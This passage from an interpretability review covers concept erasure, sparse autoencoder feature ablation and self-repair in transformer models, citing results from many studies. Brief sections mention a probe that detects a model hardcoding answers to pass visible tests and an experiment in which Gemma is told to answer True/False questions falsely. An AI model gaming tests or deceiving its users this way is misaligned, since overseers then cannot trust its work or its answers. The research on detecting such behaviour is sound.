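where β is the difference in how often t is 1 between the two groups, or 0.8 in the example. This can be zero only if y and t are unrelated or if m₁ = m₀, in which case no linear classifier can read t. If the two are correlated, an eraser that hides y from linear classifiers over all inputs must therefore either destroy the linear signal for t or leave y readable among inputs with the same t.

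He and colleagues found this effect in models that process chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to be erased was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. After LEACE, classifiers could still detect the tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. They therefore proposed a variant that erases only the differences within each diagnosis. With this variant, a linear classifier regained most of the accuracy it had lost on the main task after LEACE.

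*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds a condition to LEACE that keeps the activations' covariance with the task unchanged. A proof by He and colleagues shows that this must leave a concept correlated with the task readable within the task's classes.

Erasing y among inputs with the same right answer is a better way to test whether a network uses y. In the example, this would change only the first unit, and the network would behave exactly as before. A linear classifier could still guess y from t with 90% accuracy because the two are related in the data, even though the network would no longer represent y separately.

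### What nonlinear classifiers can still read

Equal class averages leave room for differences of other kinds. Let s be a random sign, +1 or −1, and let h = (y, sy). The second unit is 0 when y is 0, and either +1 or −1 when y is 1, so its average is 0 in both cases. LEACE sets the first unit to ½ and leaves the second alone. No linear classifier can then do better than guessing under a convex loss, but the size of the second unit still reveals y. An ordinary network layer could recover it with two ReLU units:

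ReLU(sy) + ReLU(−sy) = y

Erasers that also target nonlinear codes have improved, but they are hard to test because success against one classifier may not carry over to another. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) describes a method that prevented the type of nonlinear classifier it was designed against from recovering gender, but other types could still recover it. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), small neural networks predicted an erased concept no better than chance, while a support vector machine, another kind of classifier, was right about 80% of the time. After a further step that reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine, which shows that the information had still been present in a form they had failed to learn.

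More thorough erasure may require discarding more of the layer. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a method that aims to give the classes the same overall distribution, not only the same average, and reports that the concept becomes steadily harder to recover as fewer dimensions remain. But the loss of other information can be modest. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested whether three other types of classifier could recover gender from erased representations of short biographies. Their accuracy was within 3.1 percentage points of the 53.7% achieved by always guessing the more common gender, while accuracy on the person's profession stayed above 73%. On another dataset, the best of these classifiers reached 57.3%, compared with 50.1% for guessing.

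Erasers of this kind must be tested on both what they remove and what they preserve, because setting every activation to zero would make every classifier fail. *MANCE* (2026) trains a new nonlinear classifier to predict the erased concept and also measures accuracy on a control concept that the eraser should preserve. It then compares methods at the same permitted drop in accuracy on the control.

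Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the activations, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form, and removing it would be at least as hard as breaking the encryption. But the network's later layers could not decode it either, unless they had learned the key. To explain the network's behaviour, researchers only need to remove the information that those layers can use. However, no one knows in advance which class of classifiers can detect exactly that information, and a probe may detect less or more than the later layers can use.

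### When later layers rebuild the concept

A concept that has been made unreadable at one layer can become readable again in later layers. Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer of BERT and trained new probes on the layers after it. When the words were visible, erasure from any of the first seven layers lowered later probe accuracy by only 6 to 13 percentage points, while erasure from the layers after those lowered it by 17 to 46 points. When the words were hidden, early erasure had a much more lasting effect. After erasure at layer 2, no later probe scored above 42.1%. One likely reason is that a visible word is strong evidence of its part of speech, so later layers can work out the part of speech again from the remaining information that identifies the word.

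An erased concept can become readable again in less than one full layer. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, examined a transformer that estimates a galaxy's redshift, a stretching of its light that indicates its distance. One property they erased was how far the galaxy's light spreads across the image. They measured readability by R², the share of the property's variation that a linear probe can predict. LEACE reduced R² from 0.903 to 0 in the first block's output, but it was back up to 0.909 immediately after the second block's attention step, compared with 0.912 without erasure.

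LEACE had only made the galaxy's extent unreadable from the average over all parts of the input. Differences between parts of the image could still carry it, and the model may have recovered it through attention, which combines information from different parts.

The recovered information only partly replaced what had been erased. At the end of the network, a linear probe's R² for redshift fell from 0.918 to 0.865 after the erasure, a loss of about 0.05. As a control, Zhang and colleagues fitted an eraser to shuffled values of the same property, which lowered R² by only 0.011. Some of what the first block had stored in linear form therefore mattered for redshift. The erasure looked complete after the first block but seemed to have had no effect when probed after the second, so checking only one of these blocks would have misled a researcher.

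## What does removing a learned sparse feature show?

Concept erasure requires examples labelled for the concept. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions without labels, and a researcher can delete one to test whether the network relied on it. The deletion is simple to compute, but its result depends on the autoencoder as well as the network.

The researcher runs the network up to the autoencoder's layer and encodes the activation h. If the encoder gives the chosen feature a strength of f, and the feature's direction is d, the researcher replaces h with

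h′ = h − f·d

and lets the later layers run on. Ablating a direction subtracts everything h has along d, but here the encoder decides how much to subtract. If it gives the feature a strength of zero, the ablation changes nothing, even when h extends a long way along d.

### The part the autoencoder misses

An autoencoder rebuilds an activation h only approximately, and the difference between h and its reconstruction ĥ is the reconstruction error. Some experiments replace h with ĥ − f·d, which removes the error along with the feature. Suppose that h = (4, 1, 2) and that the autoencoder finds a feature of strength 4 along the first number and one of strength 1 along the second, but misses the third number. The later layers add the three numbers.

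| Activation passed to the later layers | Values | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 1, 2) | 7 |
| Original without the strength-1 feature | (4, 0, 2) | 6 |
| Reconstruction | (4, 1, 0) | 5 |
| Reconstruction without the strength-1 feature | (4, 0, 0) | 4 |

The feature contributes 1 to the total. Comparing the bottom row with the top row gives a drop of 3, mostly from the missing error.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) describe this confusion in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* and avoid it in two ways. When they measure accuracy, they add the error back after removing the feature, which is the same as subtracting f·d from the original activation. When they study how a feature changes the output scores, they leave the error out of both runs, so the reconstruction is the baseline. Both methods give the correct answer of 1 in the example, but only because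 the later layers just add. If the network answered "yes" whenever the total exceeded 4.5, removing the feature would change its answer when it runs on reconstructions but not when it runs on the original activations.

Suppressing a feature can have very little effect after correcting for the autoencoder's reconstruction error. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight features of an image classifier one at a time, either where the feature was most active or across the whole image. After this correction, no suppression changed the predicted class.

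The reconstruction error can also contain the information a researcher is looking for. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe on Qwen3-8B that detects code written to pass visible tests by hardcoding their answers. The error accounted for 74% of the probe's margin, and the reconstruction for the other 26%. Removing 50 features changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions on reconstructed activations but only 2.1% on the real ones. They treat this as a check to run before any feature ablation, because deleting features cannot remove information that the features do not contain.

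### What a probe reads and what the model uses

In their main experiment, Tiwari and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. A probe on layer 20 separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.98, where guessing would score 0.5. They asked whether the features the probe relied on also drive the model's answer.

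Two rankings of the autoencoder's 16,384 features had little in common, with only 22 features appearing in the top 200 of both. One is by how closely each feature's direction d aligns with the probe's direction w, measured as |w·d|. The other is by gradient, meaning how fast the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False" changes as the feature's strength changes.

Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. The next table gives averages over five runs, with 16 features removed in each case. The last column is the relative change in the probe's score.

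| Features removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The random features are a weak control because most features are inactive on any given input, so removing 16 at random hardly changes the activation. The features most aligned with the probe make a better comparison. Removing them took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the features high on both rankings, but flipped only half as many answers. The size of the change to the activation therefore can't explain why removing the features high on both rankings flipped more answers.

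The top row of the table seems to conflict with the paper's title. Tiwari and colleagues chose those features to reproduce the probe's score, without looking at the model's answers. Removing them flipped almost as many answers as deleting the probe's whole direction, which flipped 18.1%. So the features that account for the probe's score do affect the answer here. Ranking features by alignment alone failed because it ignores how strongly each one is active. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1 adds only 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 5 adds 1.5. Ranking by gradient alone has the same weakness, since removing a feature with a large gradient does nothing if its strength is already zero.

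The share of flipped answers rose to 31% with 96 features removed, then fell back to 10% with all 126 shared features removed, because the lower-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way. The removals also did not make the model honest. In a run on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. The features seem to supply evidence for answering "True", whether or not that answer is correct.

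### Ten decisions about tools

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) studied AI agents that can either answer directly or call an external tool such as a search engine. They trained a probe on autoencoder features to predict whether the next step needs a tool. The probe was right on 75.3% of new steps for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B. They then set the probe's most important features to zero and ran it again.

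| Model | Features removed | Probe decisions flipped | Average change in the probe's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 5 | 3 of 10 | 0.236 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.431 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 20 | 4 of 10 | 0.384 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50 | 0 of 10 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 200 | 1 of 10 | 0.146 |

Tatsat and Shater conclude that a few features carry much of the signal in GPT-OSS, while in Gemma it is spread over many. Ten steps per model are too few to support much of this conclusion. With 4 flips in 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, and with 1 flip in 10 it could be as high as 45%.

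The probes also differed. The GPT-OSS probe read 200 features and was trained with lasso, a penalty that tends to keep one feature from a group of similar ones and drop the rest. The Gemma probe read 2,000 features and was trained with elastic net, which tends to share the weight among similar features. These differences alone might make Gemma's signal look more spread out.

More importantly, the experiment removed features only from the probe's input, not from either language model as it ran. It therefore measures what the probe depends on, not what makes an agent call a tool. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge this and leave the test of behaviour to future work. Probes trained directly on the activations were also more accurate, at 81.8% for GPT-OSS and 81.0% for Gemma, so the probes that used features evidently lacked some of the readable information about tools.

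### A stricter test, for ungrammatical sentences

A feature for some property should affect inputs with that property and no others. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, built their experiment around this requirement. They looked for features that detect bad grammar and make a model treat the sentence as less likely. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", covering 13 grammatical phenomena. They tested six models, from GPT-2 small to the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, at four layers each.

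For every layer they picked the features that were more active on the ungrammatical sentences, set them to zero and recomputed the log-probability of each sentence. As a control they removed the same number of random features. A phenomenon passed only if one layer met three criteria:

- Removal makes ungrammatical sentences more likely, by more than the control does.
- Removal leaves grammatical sentences almost unchanged, with an average shift below 0.05 and no significant difference from the control.
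- After removal, the ungrammatical sentences are the more likely ones on average, by more than in the control.

Across the 78 combinations of six models and 13 phenomena, the effect on ungrammatical sentences was present and significant in 59. All three criteria held with significance in only one combination, which was in GPT-2 small.

| Phenomenon in GPT-2 small | Change for ungrammatical sentences | Change for grammatical sentences | Ungrammatical minus grammatical, after removal |
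|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | +0.263 | +0.229 | −0.121 |
| Determiner–noun agreement ("these books") | +0.185 | +0.046 | −0.521 |
| Control and raising ("there seems to be") | +0.022 | −0.088 | +3.176 |

In tests of subject–verb agreement, removing the feature raised the probability of grammatical sentences nearly as much as that of ungrammatical ones. Testing only ungrammatical sentences would have made the feature look like a detector of agreement errors.

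The third criterion is stricter than it needs to be. For determiner–noun agreement, removal helped the ungrammatical sentences four times as much as the grammatical ones and narrowed their disadvantage from 0.66 to 0.52, but this counts as a failure because the grammatical sentences stayed ahead. Control and raising passed the criterion with a shift of only 0.11, because the ungrammatical sentences were already ahead by 3.07 before the removal. The overall result is still negative without the third criterion, since dropping it raises the number of significant passes only from 1 to 7 of the 78.

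Hardy and Padó conclude that these models do not keep information about bad grammar separate from information about sentences in general. They acknowledge that their score may have picked the wrong features, that the relevant ones may lie in several layers, or that the detectors may be hidden inside other autoencoder features. They also ran the baseline through the autoencoder, so any detector in the reconstruction error would have been missing from every run.

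### Splitting and absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed how a concept can be hidden in this way. They asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of a word and looked for the features that carry the answer. This is a good test because the correct answer is known for every word.

Researchers have sometimes found a concept divided among several features, which is called splitting. In one autoencoder, one feature was active on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". Removing the lowercase feature has no effect on "London", so a researcher who tests only capitalised words will conclude that the model does not use the feature. In a test on a mix of both kinds of word, the measured effect shrinks in proportion to the share of capitalised words.

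Two features may also do the same job on the same input, as some units in image classifiers do. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) warns that removing one of them will then appear to have no effect on a later feature.

Absorption is harder to spot. One feature in layer 3 seemed to mean "starts with S", and it was active on most such words but not on "short". For that word, another feature, which responded to "short" and its variants, carried the first-letter information instead. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "short" feature, the model's preference for the correct letter fell far more than when they removed any other feature. Removing only the part of the "short" feature that remained after they took out the "starts with S" direction had no significant effect, so the absorbed direction had caused the drop.

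Training encourages absorption because it penalises the total strength of the active features. Let s and t be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "starts with S" and for the word "short", and let the activation on "short" be s + t. An autoencoder can rebuild it in two ways:

| Features active on "short" | Strengths | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| s and t separately | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| One combined direction, (s + t)/√2 | √2 | 1.41 |

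A sparse autoencoder can represent the word "short" with separate features for the word and for "starts with S", or with one "short" feature that combines them. Because "short" always starts with S, both options rebuild the activation exactly, but the combined feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. The "starts with S" feature is then inactive on "short", so ablating it changes nothing, even though the model is using the first letter. Ablating the "short" feature instead removes both the word and its first letter, which exaggerates the importance of the word. Linear erasure avoids this problem because it acts on the whole activation, however the autoencoder has divided it.

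Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with artificial data. An autoencoder recovered four independent features perfectly, but when they made one feature occur only alongside another, the autoencoder merged the two as in the table. They found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model autoencoders they tested, and more of it in autoencoders with larger dictionaries or fewer active features. Their measure probably understates the problem, because it counts only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates.

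### How much depends on the autoencoder

Hoang and colleagues directly tested whether a network stores a task compactly when only a few features, such as ten, carry it. They used three types of autoencoder, which differ in how training keeps most features at zero, on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Each had a dictionary of about 65,000 features. For each of four tasks, they selected the features active on at least 90% of the prompts, then removed them together at the last word. The model had answered every prompt correctly beforehand, so accuracy started at 100%.

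| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word from earlier in the text | 95.7% (5 removed) | 65.1% (5) | 64.3% (4) |
| Giving the label attached to certain words | 76.5% (25) | 18.4% (9) | 19.9% (14) |
| Applying a rule about invented words | 71.3% (78) | 47.1% (22) | 17.9% (20) |
| Translating a word | 89.9% (27) | 72.9% (14) | 66.0% (16) |

As a control, they removed the same number of other features with similar activity, repeating this twenty times for each case. Average accuracy stayed between 92.1% and 98.7%. Matching on activity makes this a much better control than drawing features at random from the whole dictionary, and the result is strong evidence that the selected features contribute to these tasks.

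Removing nine TopK features damaged the labelling task far more than removing 25 ReLU features did. Both tests used the same layer of Gemma, so the way Gemma stores the task cannot explain the difference. The ReLU autoencoder may spread the same information over features that are active less often, which the selection rule would have missed. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a probe that recognises actions in video. Removing 10 features cut its accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9% with one autoencoder, while removing 50 cut it only from 19.1% to 16.3% with another.

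The effect of removing a feature can depend on the autoencoder, even when the feature corresponds to a single word. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed features whose directions match one word in the vocabulary. This lowered the model's score for that word significantly more than removing features of similar strength in 178 of 208 tests, each on one layer with one autoencoder. However, the size of the effect varied. In Gemma-3-1B, they read word scores directly from the altered layer and checked whether the word's rank was no worse than twice the original. This was true for 90.8% of the features from one autoencoder and 68.4% of those from another. A researcher might therefore call such features redundant or call many of them necessary, depending on which autoencoder they used.

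Some of the disagreement comes from where researchers measure. A feature can be active at many words in a text, and researchers usually remove it where it is most active. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that the autoencoder determines where that is. He trained six autoencoders from the same starting weights so that each feature kept its identity across all six. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature peaked at the same word in any two of them only 13.9% of the time. Disagreement between autoencoders about particular features made up 7.6% of the variation in measured effects in that model and 11.9% in Gemma-3-1B. When he measured all six at the same words, these shares fell to about zero and 2.4%.

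Position matters within a single autoencoder as well. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examined 548 cases in which removing a feature had a noticeable effect, and in 213 of them the feature was never active at the last word. Experiments limited to the last word, such as those of Hoang and Tiwari and their colleagues, would miss these features.

These experiments support the claim that a few dozen features, and sometimes fewer than ten, can make a large and specific contribution to a task. They do not show how many features the network itself uses. The candidate features also vary between autoencoders. Noël cites earlier work in which autoencoders trained on identical data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. An experiment that finds a concept in a handful of features is therefore worth repeating with a second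 autoencoder, at the same words and with the reconstruction error left in place.

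## Why does a network often keep working after a part is removed?

A network can keep working after a researcher removes a part because other parts make up for the loss, an effect called self-repair. The best-studied case is in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues found a circuit of attention heads for indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary".

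### Name movers and their backups

In this circuit, heads in earlier layers detect that "John" appears twice and pass this information to the last position in the sentence. Three heads called name movers then attend from that position to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. If the model had no other way to copy the name, removing all three should leave it unable to choose between "Mary" and "John".

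In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three heads by setting their outputs to zero. On sentences from a single template, the average logit margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Wang and colleagues had already identified eight other heads, the backup name movers, that copy the name when the main ones are removed.

Gong and colleagues also calculated how much each head's own output contributed to the margin.

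| Contribution to the margin | Normal | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The MLP blocks also contribute to the margin, so the columns do not add up to it exactly. The backups' contribution tripled, making up for 1.11 of the 2.52 that the name movers had supplied. The other 133 heads made up for slightly more, 1.16, because as a group they went from lowering the margin to raising it. By these figures, the eight backups account for only about half of the compensation.

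Testing each group alone makes both look unimportant:

| Heads removed | Fall in the margin | Sum of single-head effects |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 8 backups | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All 11 | 1.30 | 0.67 |

Removing all eleven heads did about twice as much damage as expected from the effects of removing each one alone. Even then, about half of the margin remained, so the model has other ways of choosing the right name.

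### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a larger model doing a different task. They studied a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer language model from the Chinchilla family as it completed 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each layer, they compared two measures of importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted word. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let the later layers respond.

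For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation also deprives later layers of information. In one example, after McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads in layer 18, those in layer 20 contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

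They also found that the late MLP blocks compensated in a different way. These blocks normally lower the logit of the word the model is about to predict, and they lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two kinds of compensation together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, a linear fit on the direct effect of the ablated heads explained 92% of the variation in compensation between prompts, and almost all of the compensation there came from the MLP blocks.

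McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of compensation with a small model. An early component outputs x, which normally equals the input u. A later component adds f(x, u), and the final output is

y = x + f(x, u)

Suppose that a researcher sets x to zero and y does not change. One possibility is erasure:

f(x, u) = −x

Here the later component always cancels the early one, so y is zero both before and after the ablation. The other possibility is a backup:

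f(x, u) = 0 if x = u, and u otherwise

In this case, the later component contributes nothing until x is missing, and then supplies that value itself. The ablation leaves the output unchanged in both cases, but only the backup replaces the early component's function.

Wang and colleagues suggested that training with dropout causes self-repair. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it, though it could still strengthen self-repair in other models. They conjecture that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favour networks that can cope with the loss, but they did not test this.

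### Several causes at once

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text instead of a narrow task. They ablated single attention heads in models from several families, using up to a million tokens of text per model, and measured

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

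Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the logit barely recovered, and sometimes it ended up higher than before the ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism is unlikely to explain all self-repair, and they identified two that contribute.

One reason is erasure, in which a later component partly cancels an earlier one's output. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. The later component appears to repair the damage, but it has only stopped subtracting.

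In 2023, McDougall and colleagues found an attention head of this kind in GPT-2 small, head 10.7 (head 7 of layer 10, counting both from 0). *Every Ablation Is a Dose* describes the head as suppressing whatever token the model is currently predicting, which is known as copy suppression. The head suppresses "Mary" when the name movers promote it, and does so less when the name movers are removed.

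Rushing and Nanda found that single MLP units can partly compensate for a removed attention head. In LLaMA-7B, they ablated one late attention head on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. In over 40% of cases, one of the 11,008 units in the last MLP block alone restored at least a tenth of that effect. The responsible units changed with the text. In Pythia-160M, no unit was among the ten largest contributors to self-repair in more than 16% of the cases examined.

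The other mechanism needs no component to change its output. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains is scaled up. If no later component responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

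Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the rescaling factor S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Without rescaling, the change would be −0.5, so a 2% rescaling hides more than half of the head's contribution.

On the tokens where a head mattered most, this rescaling offset about 30% of the head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough indication, partly because they had to cap extreme values to compute it. The replacement value also affects the rescaling, since zeros tend to shorten the residual stream more than values from other text do. Zero-ablating a helpful head sometimes raised the correct token's logit.

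Rescaling should affect experiments that use the logit margin less. If the two names have logits of 15 and 12, scaling both up by 2% adds 0.30 to the right name's logit but only 0.06 to the margin. Rescaling is therefore unlikely to explain why GPT-2 small still performs so well without its name movers.

Rushing and Nanda also discuss a possible reason networks have backups, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. It holds that the residual stream contains a draft of the answer, which each layer tends to improve. Several heads may be able to copy a name, and the earliest one to do so may also write a signal that the name has been copied. If a researcher removes that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the copying.

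Two experiments fit this idea. In one, the backup name movers began to copy names when they received the residual stream that the main name movers normally receive. In the other, some heads contributed less when their own output was added to their input, as one would expect if the output contains a signal to stop. But heads that perform some basic operations, such as attending to the previous token, did not seem to have backups, so the hypothesis may hold only for some tasks.

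### Conditional co-ablation

A backup head that contributes little under normal conditions is hard to distinguish from a head that does nothing useful. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head's effect twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and rank heads by how much their effect grows. They call this method conditional co-ablation.

Let S be the set of heads already known to matter and u the head under test. z is the model's list of logits, and a subscript shows what has been removed. The score is

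growth(u) = E(z_S − z_{S and u}) − E(z − z_u)

E turns a list of logit changes v into a single number, which the method averages over sentences:

E(v) = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²

Here pᵢ is the probability that the intact model assigns to token i, and v̄ is the average of v weighted by these probabilities, so E is a weighted variance. Changes that raise every logit equally do not affect E, because they leave the probabilities unchanged. Changes to the logits of likely tokens count more.

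An example with two components shows why both measurements are necessary. Let q be 1 when the name movers are present and 0 when they are not. Component b is a backup and n is irrelevant, and both normally have an activation of 1. The margin is

q + (1 − q)b

| Removed | Margin with name movers | Margin without name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 |
| n | 1 | 1 |

With the name movers present, b and n have the same activation, and removing either one changes nothing. The gradient of the margin is also zero for both. No score based on these measurements can tell them apart. If E is the squared change in the margin, growth is 1 for b and 0 for n.

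Gong and colleagues tested how well this score separates the eight documented backups from the other 133 heads in GPT-2 small. They used ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Ranking heads by | Name movers | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head | Present | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate of that effect | Present | 0.665 |
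| Effect of removing the head | Removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect | Both | 0.941 |
| Correlation with the name movers' activity | Present | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name | Present | 0.96 |

Growth clearly outperforms every method that estimates a head's importance in the intact model. But researchers can also find these backups without removing anything, by looking for heads that are active alongside the name movers or attend to the same name (last two rows). The attention test requires knowing what a name mover does, while conditional co-ablation requires knowing only which heads to remove first. A ranking with a high ROC-AUC can still contain mistakes near the top, and only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were documented backups.

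The result depends strongly on which heads are removed first. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change to the output. When they removed the 16 closest matches instead of the name movers, the ROC-AUC averaged about 0.40, so the method was detecting a response specific to the loss of the name movers. Normalisation does not explain the result either, since holding the scaling factors at their original values raised the score from 0.941 to 0.983.

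They also tested whether the selected heads take part in the repair. After removing the name movers, they held the eight highest-ranked heads at their original outputs so they could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the documented backups fixed and an average of 0.27 for random heads. This is good evidence that the response of the selected heads, including heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed as backups, supports the answer.

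Adding backups to a circuit can also bring its response to ablation closer to the full model's. Gong and colleagues kept only a circuit's heads active, removed the name movers, and compared the fall in the margin with the fall in the full model. The two differed by 0.47 when the circuit had no backups and by 0.24 when it included the eight highest-ranked heads. The difference was smallest, at 0.18, with the eight heads that had the largest effects after the name movers were removed, but only one of those was a documented backup. A circuit can therefore match the size of the model's response without containing the right heads.

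The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker, because no other circuit has a documented list of backups. In twelve tests on GPT-2 small, covering four kinds of head, the correlation between growth and how much repair each head performed averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads that continue repeated sequences, along with ten heads chosen by growth. In every model, this did more damage than removing the main heads and ten random ones, but choosing the ten with a gradient-based method that used only the intact model worked about as well on average.

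### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* questions whether backups switch on. Full removal tests a component at only one activation level, so it can't distinguish a later component that switches on from one that always responds in proportion to its input. The study therefore changed a component's activation by controlled amounts.

The main experiments used four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in only one detail. In each model, one or two MLP units, called the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts. The study placed every value v that a researcher might give a core unit on a common scale:

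λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the unit's activations on the statement and on its partner, and Δ is the partner's activation minus the statement's. The unit takes its normal value at λ = 1 and its value for the opposite verdict at λ = −1. At λ = 0, its value carries no information about which of the two statements the model received.

For example, suppose a unit's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so that m = 4 and Δ = −4. Setting the activation to zero gives λ = −2, which pushes the model further towards "false" than the false statement would. If the average activation over the dataset is 4, mean ablation gives λ = 0 for this pair, but λ = −3 for a pair with activations of 5 and 4.5. An ordinary ablation therefore applies a different λ to each input, and the researcher doesn't choose these values. This may be one source of the noise that Rushing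 and Nanda observed.

The study then examined later directions, most of them single MLP units, whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". A direction's contribution E is the amount the margin falls when its activation is replaced with the value it takes on the partner statement. The proposed law is

E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is the contribution at λ = 0, and γ is how strongly the contribution depends on the core. In the study, a direction with negative γ is a counterweight, which contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and a direction with positive γ is a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

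One unit in Qwen2.5-7B has an own value of −1.79 and a γ of −1.16. With the core intact, its fitted contribution to the margin is −2.95, so it strongly opposes the right verdict. Neutralising the core (λ = 0) raises that contribution by 1.16, to −1.79, though the unit still opposes the right verdict.

Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This tested whether the contribution changes with the dose, but not whether the change is linear. To test linearity, the study fitted a line at λ = 1, 0 and −1 and then measured the contributions at ½ and −½. The line explained 65% to 91% of the variation at these new doses, depending on the model. Its typical error was 9% of the range over which a direction's contribution varied.

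A curve through the same three points predicted the responses at the new doses with about a sixth of the squared error. The experiment therefore supports a smooth response more firmly than a strictly linear one. A smooth response is still evidence against a sharp switch, where the contribution would stay flat at first and then jump. Beyond λ = −1 the response levels off and the law no longer applies.

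The model's weights also gave some indication of which directions would respond. The study measured how closely the core's output vector aligned with the weights through which each later direction reads the residual stream. Within each model, this alignment had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the size of γ. The alignment does not show the sign of γ, and it correlated about as strongly with a direction's normal contribution as with γ.

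The same approach gave similar results on the name-mover circuit. The core was two of the three name movers, heads 9.6 and 9.9, and the study shifted their outputs towards those for a sentence with the two names swapped. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Copy-suppression head 10.7 had the largest γ in magnitude, at −0.886, and the next largest was −0.127.

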